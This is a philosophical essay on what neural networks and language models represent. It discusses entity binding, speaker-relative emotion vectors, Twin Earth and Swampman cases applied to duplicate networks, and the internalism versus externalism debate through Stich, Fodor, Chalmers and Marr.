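The model can treat the two occurrences of "red" differently because attention depends on position. In the models discussed below, the score that determines how much a later token draws on an earlier one has the form *q*ᵀ*R*(*d*)*k*, where *q* comes from the later token's activations, *k* comes from the earlier token's, and *R*(*d*) is a rotation that depends on the distance *d* between the two tokens. Both occurrences of "red" have the same *k* at first, but they are at different distances from "hat", so they can get different scores.

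A network's total state includes where each vector occurs, just as it includes whether an activation of 6 belongs to unit 41 or unit 87. So the two occurrences of "red" are two vehicles with the same numbers. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that relations between activations can themselves represent relations between things, provided the network has operations that use those relations. Attention heads, Mallory argues, supply such operations.

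Relations matter most when a model has to track which concepts go together. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, knowing that a model represents Alice, Bob, France and Thailand doesn't tell you who lives where. Linking each name to the right country is an example of binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts which said, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds one marker to the activations for each name and a separate, matching marker to the activations for the country that goes with it. The activations for country *a* in pair *k* are then roughly *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*), where *f*(*a*) stands for the country and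 *b*(*k*) is its marker. When asked where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose marker matches Bob's.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two pairs' markers by averaging over 500 samples, then used that difference to swap the markers in a model with about 30 billion parameters.

| Markers swapped | Accuracy for the first name | Accuracy for the second name |
|---|---|---|
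| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy here measures agreement with the original text, so a score near zero means the model now puts Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The marker for the second pair goes with Bob in this text and might go with Carol in the next. It could be said to stand for Bob and then for Carol, as "the latter" does, or to always stand for "the second pair". But the bottom row of the table suggests that it has little content of its own. Swapping both sets of markers leaves the answers almost unchanged, so Bob's marker needs to match Thailand's, but which marker they share hardly matters. Markers also carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, markers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared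 with 88% for the task's own markers and 33% for guessing. Markers resemble the letters *x* and *y* in algebra, which have no fixed reference but must be used consistently within a problem.

On either description, the network differs between the two texts, because the activations for Bob contain the marker and *f*(Bob), while those for Carol contain the marker and *f*(Carol).

Models do not rely only on markers. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which models used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which tested nine models on ten tasks, found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable for items in the middle of a text. Models supplement it by using the content of the item bound to the answer, or a direct pointer to the answer.

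### The present speaker's emotions

Conversations have turns, as Othello does, and a language model might represent the participants as "user" and "assistant" or as "whoever is speaking" and "the other one". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated this for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They generated dialogues in which the human and the AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. For each of 171 emotions, they extracted vectors for the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion, both on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns.

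The vector for the assistant's fear changed depending on who was speaking, as the table shows. If the model had one set of vectors for each character, that vector would have been much the same on everyone's turns.

| | On the human's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's fear | present-speaker vector | other-speaker vector |
| Assistant's fear | other-speaker vector | present-speaker vector |

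Vectors of the same kind were very similar, while present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles. The pattern held when two characters with generic names replaced the human and the assistant.

This case closely parallels "mine" and "yours", and the constant interpretation is again attractive. On that interpretation, the vector always stands for the fear of whoever is speaking, and the model's other states specify who that is, since the text of a conversation shows whose turn it is. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that these vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant at the current token and don't continuously track any one character's state. The model can still keep track of a character by attending back to earlier tokens. So a researcher who monitors the vector for desperation has to note whose turn it is before concluding anything about the assistant.

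The evidence is a little weaker than for Othello-GPT, because it consists of similarities between vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues did show that adding emotion vectors changes the model's behaviour, but they took those vectors from stories, and the story vectors are only similar to the present-speaker vectors. A stricter test would add a vector from the human's turns during the assistant's turns and check whether it has the same effect as a vector from the assistant's own turns.

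There is also some evidence for representations specific to the user, but it is hard to assess. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on a Llama 2 chat model, and the probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that the wording of the conversations alone predicts these traits with 92% to 98% accuracy. The probes' high scores therefore don't show that the model computes anything about the user beyond what a simple classifier can learn from the words.

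### When nothing in the network records the difference

In all these cases, when the content differs under the shifting interpretation, something else in the network differs too. But we can construct a case where nothing in the network differs. Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Is today a public holiday in France?" on 14 July and again on 15 July. The prompt contains no date, and the chatbot has no access to a clock and makes no random choices. Every activation is the same on both days, and so is the answer. A "yes" would be right on 14 July, which is a public holiday, and wrong on 15 July.

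On the shifting interpretation, the state that the word "today" produces stands first for 14 July and then for 15 July. This interpretation makes the internal-difference requirement false even for total states, because the content changes without any change in the network. On the constant interpretation, the state stands for "the day of this conversation" both times, and the answer is right once and wrong once because the days differ.

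Nothing inside the network can support the shifting interpretation here, because identical states lead to identical processing. Any support has to come from outside, for example from the fact that the user is asking about 14 July and will take the answer to be about that day. The two runs are in effect duplicates in different surroundings, so their contents can differ only if surroundings help determine content.

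## Can two identical networks represent different things?

The chatbot that gives the same answer about a public holiday on two different days is one network whose circumstances have changed. Philosophers have mostly argued about pairs of thinkers who are internally identical but live in different surroundings. If their thoughts can differ in content, then perhaps a network and its duplicate can also represent different things.

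### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known example takes place in 1750, before anyone knew the chemical structure of water. Oscar lives on Earth. Far away is Twin Earth, which matches Earth in every detail and even has a duplicate of Oscar, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rain isn't H₂O. It is a different compound, which Putnam called XYZ, and nobody in 1750 can tell the two liquids apart. Both men say "Water is wet." The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) presents it, goes roughly like this:

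1. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same intrinsic properties.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and Twin Oscar's word "water" refers to XYZ.
3. So intrinsic properties don't determine what a person's words refer to.
4. The meaning of a word determines what it refers to.
5. So intrinsic properties don't determine what a person's words mean.

Other philosophers extended the argument to thoughts. Twin Oscar has never seen water or heard of it, so the belief he expresses by saying "Water is wet" can't be about water, even though it plays the same part in his mental life as Oscar's belief plays in Oscar's.

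The first premise is false because human bodies are mostly water, but Putnam had other examples without this flaw, such as one that swaps aluminium and molybdenum. The second premise is more important. Putnam defended it by arguing that people in 1750 already used "water" for a natural kind, whose members share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. If Oscar had travelled to Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and said "That's water", he would have been wrong, although it would have taken a chemist to show him why. Peter Unger, however, suggested that XYZ might count as a kind of water, depending on the details of the story.

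### When only the community differs

In Tyler Burge's 1979 example, the physical surroundings stay the same but other people use a word differently. A patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so his belief is false. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same internal states, growing up in a community where people also use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments of the thigh. He would still say "I have arthritis in my thigh", but he would be expressing a different belief, which could be true.

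The example depends on deference, since the patient means by "arthritis" whatever the doctors mean by it. If he had decided on his own to use the word for a kind of headache, other people's usage wouldn't affect what he meant. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, so if he is right, externalism isn't limited to natural kinds.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, Tim Crane replies that the patient has the same concept in both communities. This concept covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints, and in the actual community he uses the wrong word for it. This reply seems stronger against Burge than a similar one would be against Putnam, because the patient has misunderstood a word and Oscar hasn't.

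### The same weights from different worlds

A Twin Earth example is easier to construct for networks than for people. Training takes data *D* and random choices *r*, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and produces weights *w* = *T*(*D*, *r*). If *D* and *r* are the same, so is *w*. Books written on Earth before 1750 match those on Twin Earth letter for letter. So if engineers on each planet train a language model on their own planet's old books, with the same random choices, the two networks will have identical weights, even though one learned from text about H₂O and the other from text about XYZ.

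Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe a more drastic case in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They argue that if everything else about the training text stayed the same, a network trained on this community's text would plausibly learn "exactly the same weights" as one trained on English.

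People often copy networks, so real duplicates are common. *Making AI Intelligible* describes a network that learns to recognise ducks on a computer in Oslo and is then emailed to a computer in Austin. The book leaves open whether the copy's states are about ducks. An externalist can easily say they are, since the copy inherits its weights from a network that learned from photographs of ducks. To test whether history matters, we need duplicates with different histories, like the two planets' language models.

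### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

Both language models print "water". If the word refers to H₂O in one case and XYZ in the other, identical networks can at least produce outputs with different meanings. But it is controversial whether a language model's words refer to anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could come about. Ants might trace it in the sand by accident, and then it would mean nothing. Or Luke, who is taking a logic class, might send it in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it was wrong, because Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's message is therefore a false claim about Peano.

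Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosopher Saul Kripke in holding that Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of the word's history. Luke's use of it goes back through other speakers to Peano himself. If Luke's beliefs fixed the reference, he would be talking about Gödel, because his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. A language model trained on the same sentence has a similar connection to Peano. It receives only strings of text, but those strings have a history, whether or not the model has access to it. For the two planets, this view implies that "water" traces back to H₂O in one model's training text and to XYZ in the other's.

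The history helps only if the model belongs to the community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model may belong, because it uses words in fairly ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to exchange messages through a screen. They expect most people to accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person, and readers probably assume that he means something by his messages.

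In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag objects that history alone doesn't fix reference even for people. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, you have to cite a difference between them. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ on Earth when people there learned to use the word. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of water anyone has named contained oxygen, so the word's history leads back to oxygen too.

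Ostertag argues that chemists don't always reserve "water" for pure H₂O. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask will accept impure water. If ordinary speakers relied on chemists for the strict meaning, they would have to defer only to the uses in which chemists mean pure H₂O, and something other than history would have to determine which uses those are.

This is a good objection to the claim that history is sufficient, but it doesn't challenge the difference in reference between the two planets, because Ostertag accepts that history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. Something inside the speaker or network might rule out oxygen. A language model uses "water" and "oxygen" differently, for instance by writing that people drink water and breathe oxygen. Duplicates share these patterns, which could establish that "water" refers to a liquid, while history could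 settle which liquid. Most externalists can accept this, and *Making AI Intelligible* also allows that internal states help determine what words refer to.

Ostertag also points out that Kripke didn't rely on history alone. He also required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer referring to the emperor. So either language models need intentions of this kind to refer, or Kripke was wrong to require them. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention could be very slight, as it must be in young children, and they leave open whether a language model could have it.

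### Replacing intentions with training

*Making AI Intelligible* looks for a version of Kripke's theory that doesn't require intentions. Its main example is SmartCredit, a fictional network that rates people who apply for loans. SmartCredit has never named anything or intended to defer to anyone, but it has been trained. Programmers labelled the files of past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk", gave the files to the network, scored its outputs against the labels, and adjusted its weights to improve the score. The book proposes that this process connects the output "high risk" to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony connects a name to a baby.

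A system's training may fit several properties. Suppose a programmer labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, "high risk" by mistake. SmartCredit might then be connected to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of A, B and C. Or suppose SmartCredit makes its worst errors on people who speculate in bitcoin. Its output might mean "high risk" or "either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk borrower of some other kind", depending on how one fills in the theory. The book recommends choosing the version that would give the system's users the most knowledge, and says this depends partly on how many bitcoin speculators there are and whether the bank lends to them.

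This seems to allow two copies of SmartCredit with the same weights *and* the same training to represent different properties because different banks use them. That is much harder to accept than Twin Earth. When a bank changes its lending policy, it changes what it should do with SmartCredit's outputs, but it doesn't seem to change what they mean. Someone could accept that training fixes content but deny that users' interests help to decide how.

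### Is the output meaningless without intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that no theory of this sort can do without intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which means her intention, rather than the most natural interpretation, settled what "bat" meant. They argue more generally that any string of letters could have endless meanings in endless possible languages, so a speaker always needs some attitude, perhaps unconscious, that ties her words to one of them.

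They argue that language models have no such attitudes. The model receives tokens, which needn't correspond to words, and each token starts out as the same vector regardless of what the writer meant by it. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens. On this view, readers supply the meaning of the output, as they would with the ants' sentence in the sand.

Attention weakens the point about vectors. The token "bat" starts with the same vector in every text, but attention soon makes its activations differ between a text about cricket and a text about caves, and these activations affect what the model writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. So if the model's activations represent cricket bats in one text and flying animals in the other, the model might have something close to what they require.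 But whether the activations represent these things is the question in dispute.

The meaning of a network's output is also separate from what its internal states represent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves the meaning of the original. Presumably no part of the copier represents pesticides, the book's subject. So even if the two planets' models print words that refer to different liquids, we need a further argument to show that their activations represent different liquids.

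### Function from history

The brain area that Baker and colleagues imagine, which responds to faces and also to some electrical outlets, illustrates a general puzzle that Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that this problem led many philosophers to theories based on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it fails to, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating dogs, and it misrepresents when it occurs without a dog.

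Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander base such functions mainly on natural selection. Nicholas Shea also allows functions that come from learning or design, which makes his theory easier to apply to networks. Training kept and strengthened the weights that make unit 41 respond to dogs because those weights helped the classifier label dogs correctly. So the unit arguably has the function of indicating dogs.

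Suppose that Twin Earth has animals that look exactly like dogs but have a different ancestry, and that a duplicate classifier learned from photographs of them. If we show both classifiers the same photograph of one of these animals, unit 41 goes to 6 in each. On the view that training gave the units different functions, this same state misrepresents the animal as a dog in Earth's classifier but represents it correctly in Twin Earth's.

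But training may not have given the units different functions. Every photograph of a dog was also a photograph of something that looks like a dog, so training rewarded the classifier's response to both equally. Philosophers have had the same argument about frogs, which snap at flies and also at any small dark thing that moves. Millikan bases the content of the frog's internal state on what the frog needs from it to survive, so she says it represents food. Neander puts more weight on what the state responds to, so she says it represents something small, dark and moving. If we follow Neander, unit 41 may represent only a dog-like appearance, in which case the two classifiers have the same content. So a theory can base content on history without implying that these duplicates differ.

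### Swampman and a network with random weights

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp reduces him to ashes and, by coincidence, creates an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends as Davidson would have. According to Davidson, Swampman has no thoughts, because nothing has yet caused his words to be about anything. Many people find this hard to believe, which is a problem for any theory that bases content on history alone. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But as Landau and Keren explain, Shea thinks they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results.

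Suppose someone fills in the weights of a tiny classifier at random, and they happen to match those of a trained network. If the classifier has 100 weights, each stored in 8 bits, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible settings, or more than 10²⁴⁰, so this will never happen in practice. But it is possible, and if unit 41 has an activation of 6 for beagles in the trained network, it would in the random one too.

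How the random network came into use also matters. If someone generated huge numbers of random networks and kept this one because it sorted dogs well, that would be a crude form of training, and it could give unit 41 a function. The network is like Swampman only if nobody selected it for its performance. The table compares the implications of three accounts of what fixes content, assuming that training gives unit 41 the function of indicating a kind of animal rather than an appearance.

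| What fixes content | Trained on Earth | Duplicate trained on Twin Earth | Random duplicate in use on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Dogs | Twin dogs | Nothing |
| Normal causes in its present surroundings | Dogs | Twin dogs | Dogs |
| Internal states alone | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |

As the middle row shows, some externalist theories base content on what a state carries information about under normal conditions rather than on history. The random network's states could carry information about dogs as soon as someone connected the network to a camera.

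The top row is strange but not absurd. If a surgeon made a mark that looked exactly like a mosquito bite, it still wouldn't be one, because no mosquito made it. But most people don't think representing dogs is similar to being a mosquito bite. A researcher given the trained network and the random one would get the same results from every probe and intervention, and would probably describe both in the same way. People who think history matters can reply that the random network can't be wrong about anything, even when it labels a fox "dog", because it was never supposed to do anything. If people keep using it because it works, it may acquire a function, though there would be no exact moment at which unit 41 started to represent dogs.

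### What grounding requires

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use theories of this kind to ask whether a language model's vectors can be about the world independently of anyone's interpretation. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links from words to sensory experience, to other words, and to a database of facts. All of these connect one representation to another. The relevant kind is referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about.

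In one thought experiment, brain implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a ball and the feel of kicking one, but it would still be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text. The thought experiment is meant to show that cameras and bodies aren't enough for referential grounding, and that a model trained only on text doesn't necessarily lack it.

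Coelho Mollo and Millière's own requirement has a causal part and a historical part. A state must carry information about something because of a causal connection with it, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. Selection or learning must also have given the state a function that it can fail to perform, so that misrepresentation is possible. They argue that some language models meet these conditions, particularly those trained further on people's ratings of their answers.

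Ratings might matter because they can depend on facts outside the text, whereas the earlier training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. From that earlier training alone, one could conclude that the model's states have functions that concern only text. The states of the Earth and Twin Earth models would then have the same functions, since both models learned from the same strings, and even a theory based on history would imply that they represent the same thing. But a rater who knows that the local lake has dried up may mark down an answer that recommends swimming in it, and on Earth that is a fact about H₂O. If the raters on Twin Earth gave the same ratings to the same answers, the networks would stay identical while their functions came to involve different liquids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably reject this, because they regard such further training as more practice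 at predicting tokens.

### The internalist reply

Some internalists deny that Twin Earth reveals any difference in content. Gabriel Segal points to concepts like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released in burning. Phlogiston doesn't exist, yet the concept guided the chemists' reasoning and experiments. Their surroundings couldn't have supplied its content in the way Putnam describes, so perhaps Oscar's surroundings don't supply the content of his concept of water either. Paul Boghossian imagines Dry Earth, whose inhabitants are duplicates of us but only have the illusion of a clear liquid in their lakes. Externalists have to explain what these people's "water" thoughts are about.

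Others accept Putnam's conclusion and argue that duplicates share a second kind of content, called narrow content. Chalmers gives the most detailed version in *The Nature of Narrow Content*. He defines it using scenarios, which are complete ways the world might be that you can't rule out by reasoning alone. Each scenario has a marked person and time, like the "you are here" on a map. The thought "There is water in my pool", one of his examples, is true in some scenarios and false in others. A thought's narrow content is this pattern of truth and falsehood.

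| Liquid in the lakes around the thinker | Liquid in the pool | "There is water in my pool" |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | True |
| XYZ | XYZ | True |
| XYZ | H₂O | False |

The last row may be surprising, but if you found out that all the lakes around you had always been filled with XYZ, you should conclude that water is XYZ and that whatever is in your pool isn't water. Oscar and Twin Oscar should fill in the right-hand column the same way, so their thoughts have the same narrow content.

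The concept of water works similarly. Its narrow content is a function *N* from scenarios to substances, with *N*(Earth) = H₂O and *N*(Twin Earth) = XYZ. Both men have the same *N*, but their wide contents differ because they are in different places, where *N* gives different results. Chalmers roughly describes *N* as picking out "the clear, drinkable liquid" near the marked person, but he stresses that any such description is only an approximation. For Burge's patient, the description would be something like "the disease that people around here call 'arthritis'".

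Chalmers also has a general argument that this content is narrow. A duplicate of Oscar could use the same reasoning to work out whatever Oscar could about water from a full description of a scenario. The description has to avoid words that, like "water", are open to Twin Earth examples, because the duplicates might understand them differently.

If Chalmers is right, two networks must differ internally to differ in narrow content, but not to differ in wide content. Internalists and externalists can then agree about Twin Earth and still disagree about which kind of content matters, for instance in explaining what a network does.

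### Is narrow content really content?

A common objection is that narrow content isn't content, because it can't be true or false. Twin Earth seems to show that the conditions under which a thought is true depend on the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers answers in *The Components of Content* that narrow content has truth conditions of its own, since it determines whether the thought is true in each scenario. This seems right for someone like Oscar, because his thought rules out some ways the world might be even if he doesn't know which liquid is in the lakes.

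The objection that narrow content is hard to specify is more serious, particularly for networks. Chalmers defines narrow content by what a thinker should conclude after considering a complete description of a scenario. A language model can at least process a description of Twin Earth and answer questions about it, but a classifier takes only photographs and can't consider anything. Defining the narrow content of unit 41 instead as whatever sort of picture would drive it to 6 brings back the disjunction problem. The content would then include foxes in bad light and some of the altered noise that Feather and colleagues produced, which people can't recognise as anything, so unit 41 would never be wrong.

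"Around here" is also less clear for a language model than for Oscar. If someone moves Earth's model to a computer on Twin Earth without changing it, the nearest lakes contain XYZ, but all its training text came from people who lived beside H₂O. A better approximation of what it means by "water" might be "the clear liquid that the people who wrote the training text called 'water'". This makes the model resemble Burge's patient more than Oscar, because what the word picks out depends on how other people used it.

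Duplicate networks may not even share the content "clear liquid". Narrow content has to be the same in all duplicates, including the network that learned its weights from English*. In English*, "clear" and "liquid" also have very different meanings, so there seems to be no reason to think that network's states are about a clear liquid. Someone who thinks that English* is possible could say that the networks share only something like "whatever the writers called 'water'", which is very little content.

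An internalist could reply that English* isn't possible, because the patterns in a text reveal a lot about its subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers showed the language model GPT-3 the numerical codes that computers use for a few colours, and asked it for the codes of other colours. It did well, which suggests that the relations among its colour words resemble the relations among the colours. The speakers of English* would need a different subject with the same relations, both for colour and for every other topic people write about. You can always invent such a subject if you allow sufficiently artificial relations, but it is much less likely that a community could talk about it in the same sentences we use for lakes and rain.

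## Should an explanation of a network ignore differences that lie outside it?

Suppose externalists are right that the language models trained on Earth and Twin Earth represent different liquids. The models still give identical outputs for identical prompts. A researcher who wants to explain those outputs might therefore ignore which liquid each model represents, just as a mechanic doesn't need to know who owns a car. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether psychologists should likewise ignore such differences when they explain people's behavior.

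### Stich's autonomy principle

*Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (Stich, 1978) proposed that psychologists should explain behaviour using only the properties that a person would share with an exact physical replica. Stich called this the principle of psychological autonomy. The properties must supervene on the person's current, internal, physical state, so they cannot depend on the person's history or surroundings.

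Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. If the person who told him this was only guessing, Jones doesn't know it, but he still believes it and writes the same answer. Stich concludes that a psychologist can explain the answer by Jones's belief and ignore whether he has knowledge. Stich treats remembering the same way, because someone who only seems to remember an event will behave like someone who really does.

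In a 1983 book, Stich supported the principle with the replacement argument. If someone replaced you overnight with an exact replica, the replica would do tomorrow whatever you would have done. So a psychologist should be able to explain what you do without mentioning anything the replica lacks, such as your past. Such replacement is routine with networks. A company can stop a chatbot in one data centre and start a copy in another with the same stored keys and values, and the user cannot tell.

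The principle rules out many ordinary explanations. Stich assumes that if one belief is true and another is false, they are different beliefs. He imagines that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem and that his newly made replica sincerely claims to have tasted one too. His belief is true and the replica's is false, so they have different beliefs. A psychologist who follows the principle therefore can't cite either belief to explain why they both say they have tasted the wine. Stich also imagines that someone freezes him, ships him to Iceland and thaws him a century or two later. He still believes that there are many strawberry farms nearby, but he is now wrong, as the chatbot is when it says "yes" about the public holiday a day late.

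The argument is weakest where it assumes that a true belief and a false one cannot be the same belief. Stich concedes in an appendix that if Jones believes he will win the next presidential election, and Smith believes the same of himself, saying they have the same belief is as natural as saying they have different ones. If we say they have the same belief, then replicas can share a belief even when only one of them is right. Psychologists could then accept the principle and still use beliefs in their explanations, which is what defenders of narrow content hope to do.

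### Fodor's methodological solipsism

Jerry Fodor reached a similar position by assuming that thinking is computation. In a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, he also assumed that a computation responds only to the form of its symbols, not to their truth or to what they refer to. He called this second assumption the formality condition. He argued that two thoughts can therefore differ in content only if they involve representations with different forms, which is a version of the internal-difference requirement. A psychologist who accepts this requirement studies the mind without assuming that anything outside it exists, an approach that Putnam had named "methodological solipsism".

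One of Fodor's examples is a program that Terry Winograd described in 1971. It answered typed questions about some imaginary blocks and rearranged them on request. Winograd had set up the program's memory as it would have been if the blocks had existed. Fodor concludes that all the program's beliefs were false and that this made no difference to how it ran.

Fodor also argued that what people do depends on how they represent things. Suppose John wants to meet the girl who lives next door. If he thinks of her as the girl next door, he will probably ring her bell. But if he believes that the girl he wants to meet lives in Latvia, he won't, even though she lives next door.

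Fodor thought that form leaves some questions about content open. Sam and Misha may each have a thought of exactly the same form, "I'm ill", and then behave the same way, though only Sam is ill. Fodor recommended classifying thoughts by form to explain why the two men behave alike. To respect the intuition that their beliefs differ, he recommended a second classification based partly on what the thoughts refer to.

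But he doubted that there would ever be a science of how thoughts relate to their objects. He claimed that psychologists would need a description like "NaCl", which only chemists can supply, to state a law connecting thoughts about salt with salt. Since people can think about anything, psychologists would have to wait until all the other sciences were finished. This requirement seems too strict. People knew that salty food makes you thirsty long before anyone knew what salt was made of. And the developers of a classifier can usually use labelled photographs to connect its states with dogs.

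### The argument from causal powers

Fodor's later argument, from 1987, doesn't depend on symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes it, together with a similar one by Colin McGinn, as an objection to externalism. Applied to networks, it goes roughly like this:

1. A science that explains what networks do should classify their states by their causal powers, meaning what the states can bring about.
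2. The states of duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. So this science should classify the states of duplicates together, even if their contents differ.

Fodor accepted that many sciences classify things by their relations, so such categories are not counterexamples to his view. A planet is a planet partly because it orbits a star, and a tapeworm is a parasite because it lives off another animal. Orbiting a star affects a planet's path, and so what it can collide with. Fodor objected only to classifying things by relations that don't affect what they can do. If a network becomes the most downloaded classifier in Norway, it gains a relational property, but it labels every photograph as it did before. Fodor would say the same about a network's connection with XYZ rather than H₂O.

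Even the formal properties that Fodor relied on are partly relational. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (reprinted in his collected papers, 2011), Stich points out that a brain state has a syntactic form only because of how it interacts with other brain states. But duplicates share these relations, so the relations give us no reason to look beyond the system.

Externalists have a stronger argument when they ask what the science is meant to explain. Suppose two duplicate robots send the same commands to their wheels. In one room the commands take the robot to the door, and in the other they take it into a bookcase. The robots behave identically if we only want to explain the wheel commands, but to explain why one of them reached the door, we have to mention where the door was. Whether a network names the right disease also depends on something outside it, the patient.

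Still, the difference between the rooms is enough to explain why only one robot reached the door, so we don't have to say that the robots' states differ in content. One of Stich's own examples is similar. In 1700 an ancestor of his hears that lizards dissolve in water and tries to dissolve one, but fails. The ancestor's duplicate on Twin Earth hears the same story and succeeds, because some lizards there do dissolve in XYZ. The differences between the liquids and between the lizards explain why only the duplicate succeeds, whatever the two men's beliefs are about.

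Content seems more useful for explaining a pattern. Suppose a robot with a camera starts from twenty different places in a room and reaches the door every time. It sends different wheel commands each time, so a list of commands leaves out what the runs have in common. Fodor could accept this. He argued that we have to investigate to find out which descriptions of behaviour are useful to psychologists. When Elizabeth is rude to Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, she also insults the man she will marry, but her state of mind can explain only the rudeness. "Going to the door" looks like a useful description of the robot's behaviour. But a duplicate robot in the same room would go to the same door, even if it had learned about doors on Twin Earth. So the pattern gives us a reason to mention the surroundings, but not to classify duplicates differently.

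Some externalists, including Burge, accept that the immediate causes of behaviour are local but still see good reason to classify thoughts by what they are about. Others argue that relations to distant objects can be causally relevant indirectly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Chalmers answer that the relevant relations are usually conceptual rather than causal. Oscar's connection with H₂O may make his thought count as a thought about water, but it doesn't give the thought any further effects.

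### Cracks, shadows and Marr's theory of vision

Philosophers have tested these arguments on a scientific theory, the account of vision that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Egan explains in *How to Think about Mental Content* that, in Marr's theory, an early stage of vision uses the brightness at each point of the image on the retina to find where brightness changes sharply. The visual system does this by calculating ∇²(*G* ∗ *I*), where *I* is the image, *G* ∗ means blurring it with a bell-shaped curve to remove noise, and ∇² measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing.

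In a single row of points with no blurring, this amounts to adding the brightness of a point's two neighbours and subtracting twice its own. Suppose the row goes from dark to light between the third and fourth points:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Result | – | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | – |

The result changes from positive to negative exactly where the brightness jumps. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing. If zero-crossings appear in the same place under different amounts of blurring, they usually mark something in the scene, such as the edge of an object or a change in lighting.

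Burge argued that the contents a theory like Marr's assigns to visual states depend on the surroundings. Suppose a visual state normally occurs when someone looks at a thin crack in the pavement. In another world, where light behaves differently, a duplicate of this person normally goes into the same state when looking at a thin shadow. Marr wanted to explain how people succeed in seeing what is around them. So, according to Burge, a scientist using Marr's theory should say that the state represents a crack in the first world and a shadow in the second.

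Gabriel Segal replied that the scientist could assign the state the same content in both worlds, by taking it to represent a broader category that includes both cracks and shadows of that appearance. The two interpretations differ mainly in what counts as a mistake. If the first person sees a thin shadow and goes into the usual state, Burge would say that the visual system has misrepresented a shadow as a crack. On Segal's interpretation, the visual system has made no mistake, though the person might still falsely believe that the pavement is cracked. We can't tell which interpretation is right from the calculation or from anything the person does next.

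Egan adapts an example from Segal to argue for a conclusion that Segal wouldn't accept. She imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects on Earth. Its duplicate on Twin Earth, Twin Visua, has states that vary with shadows. Both mechanisms help their owners to see what is where. A publisher asks the writer of a textbook on Visua for an edition that will sell on both planets, so the writer says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. Sales fall on Earth, because readers there wanted to know how they see edges and now need an appendix to find out.

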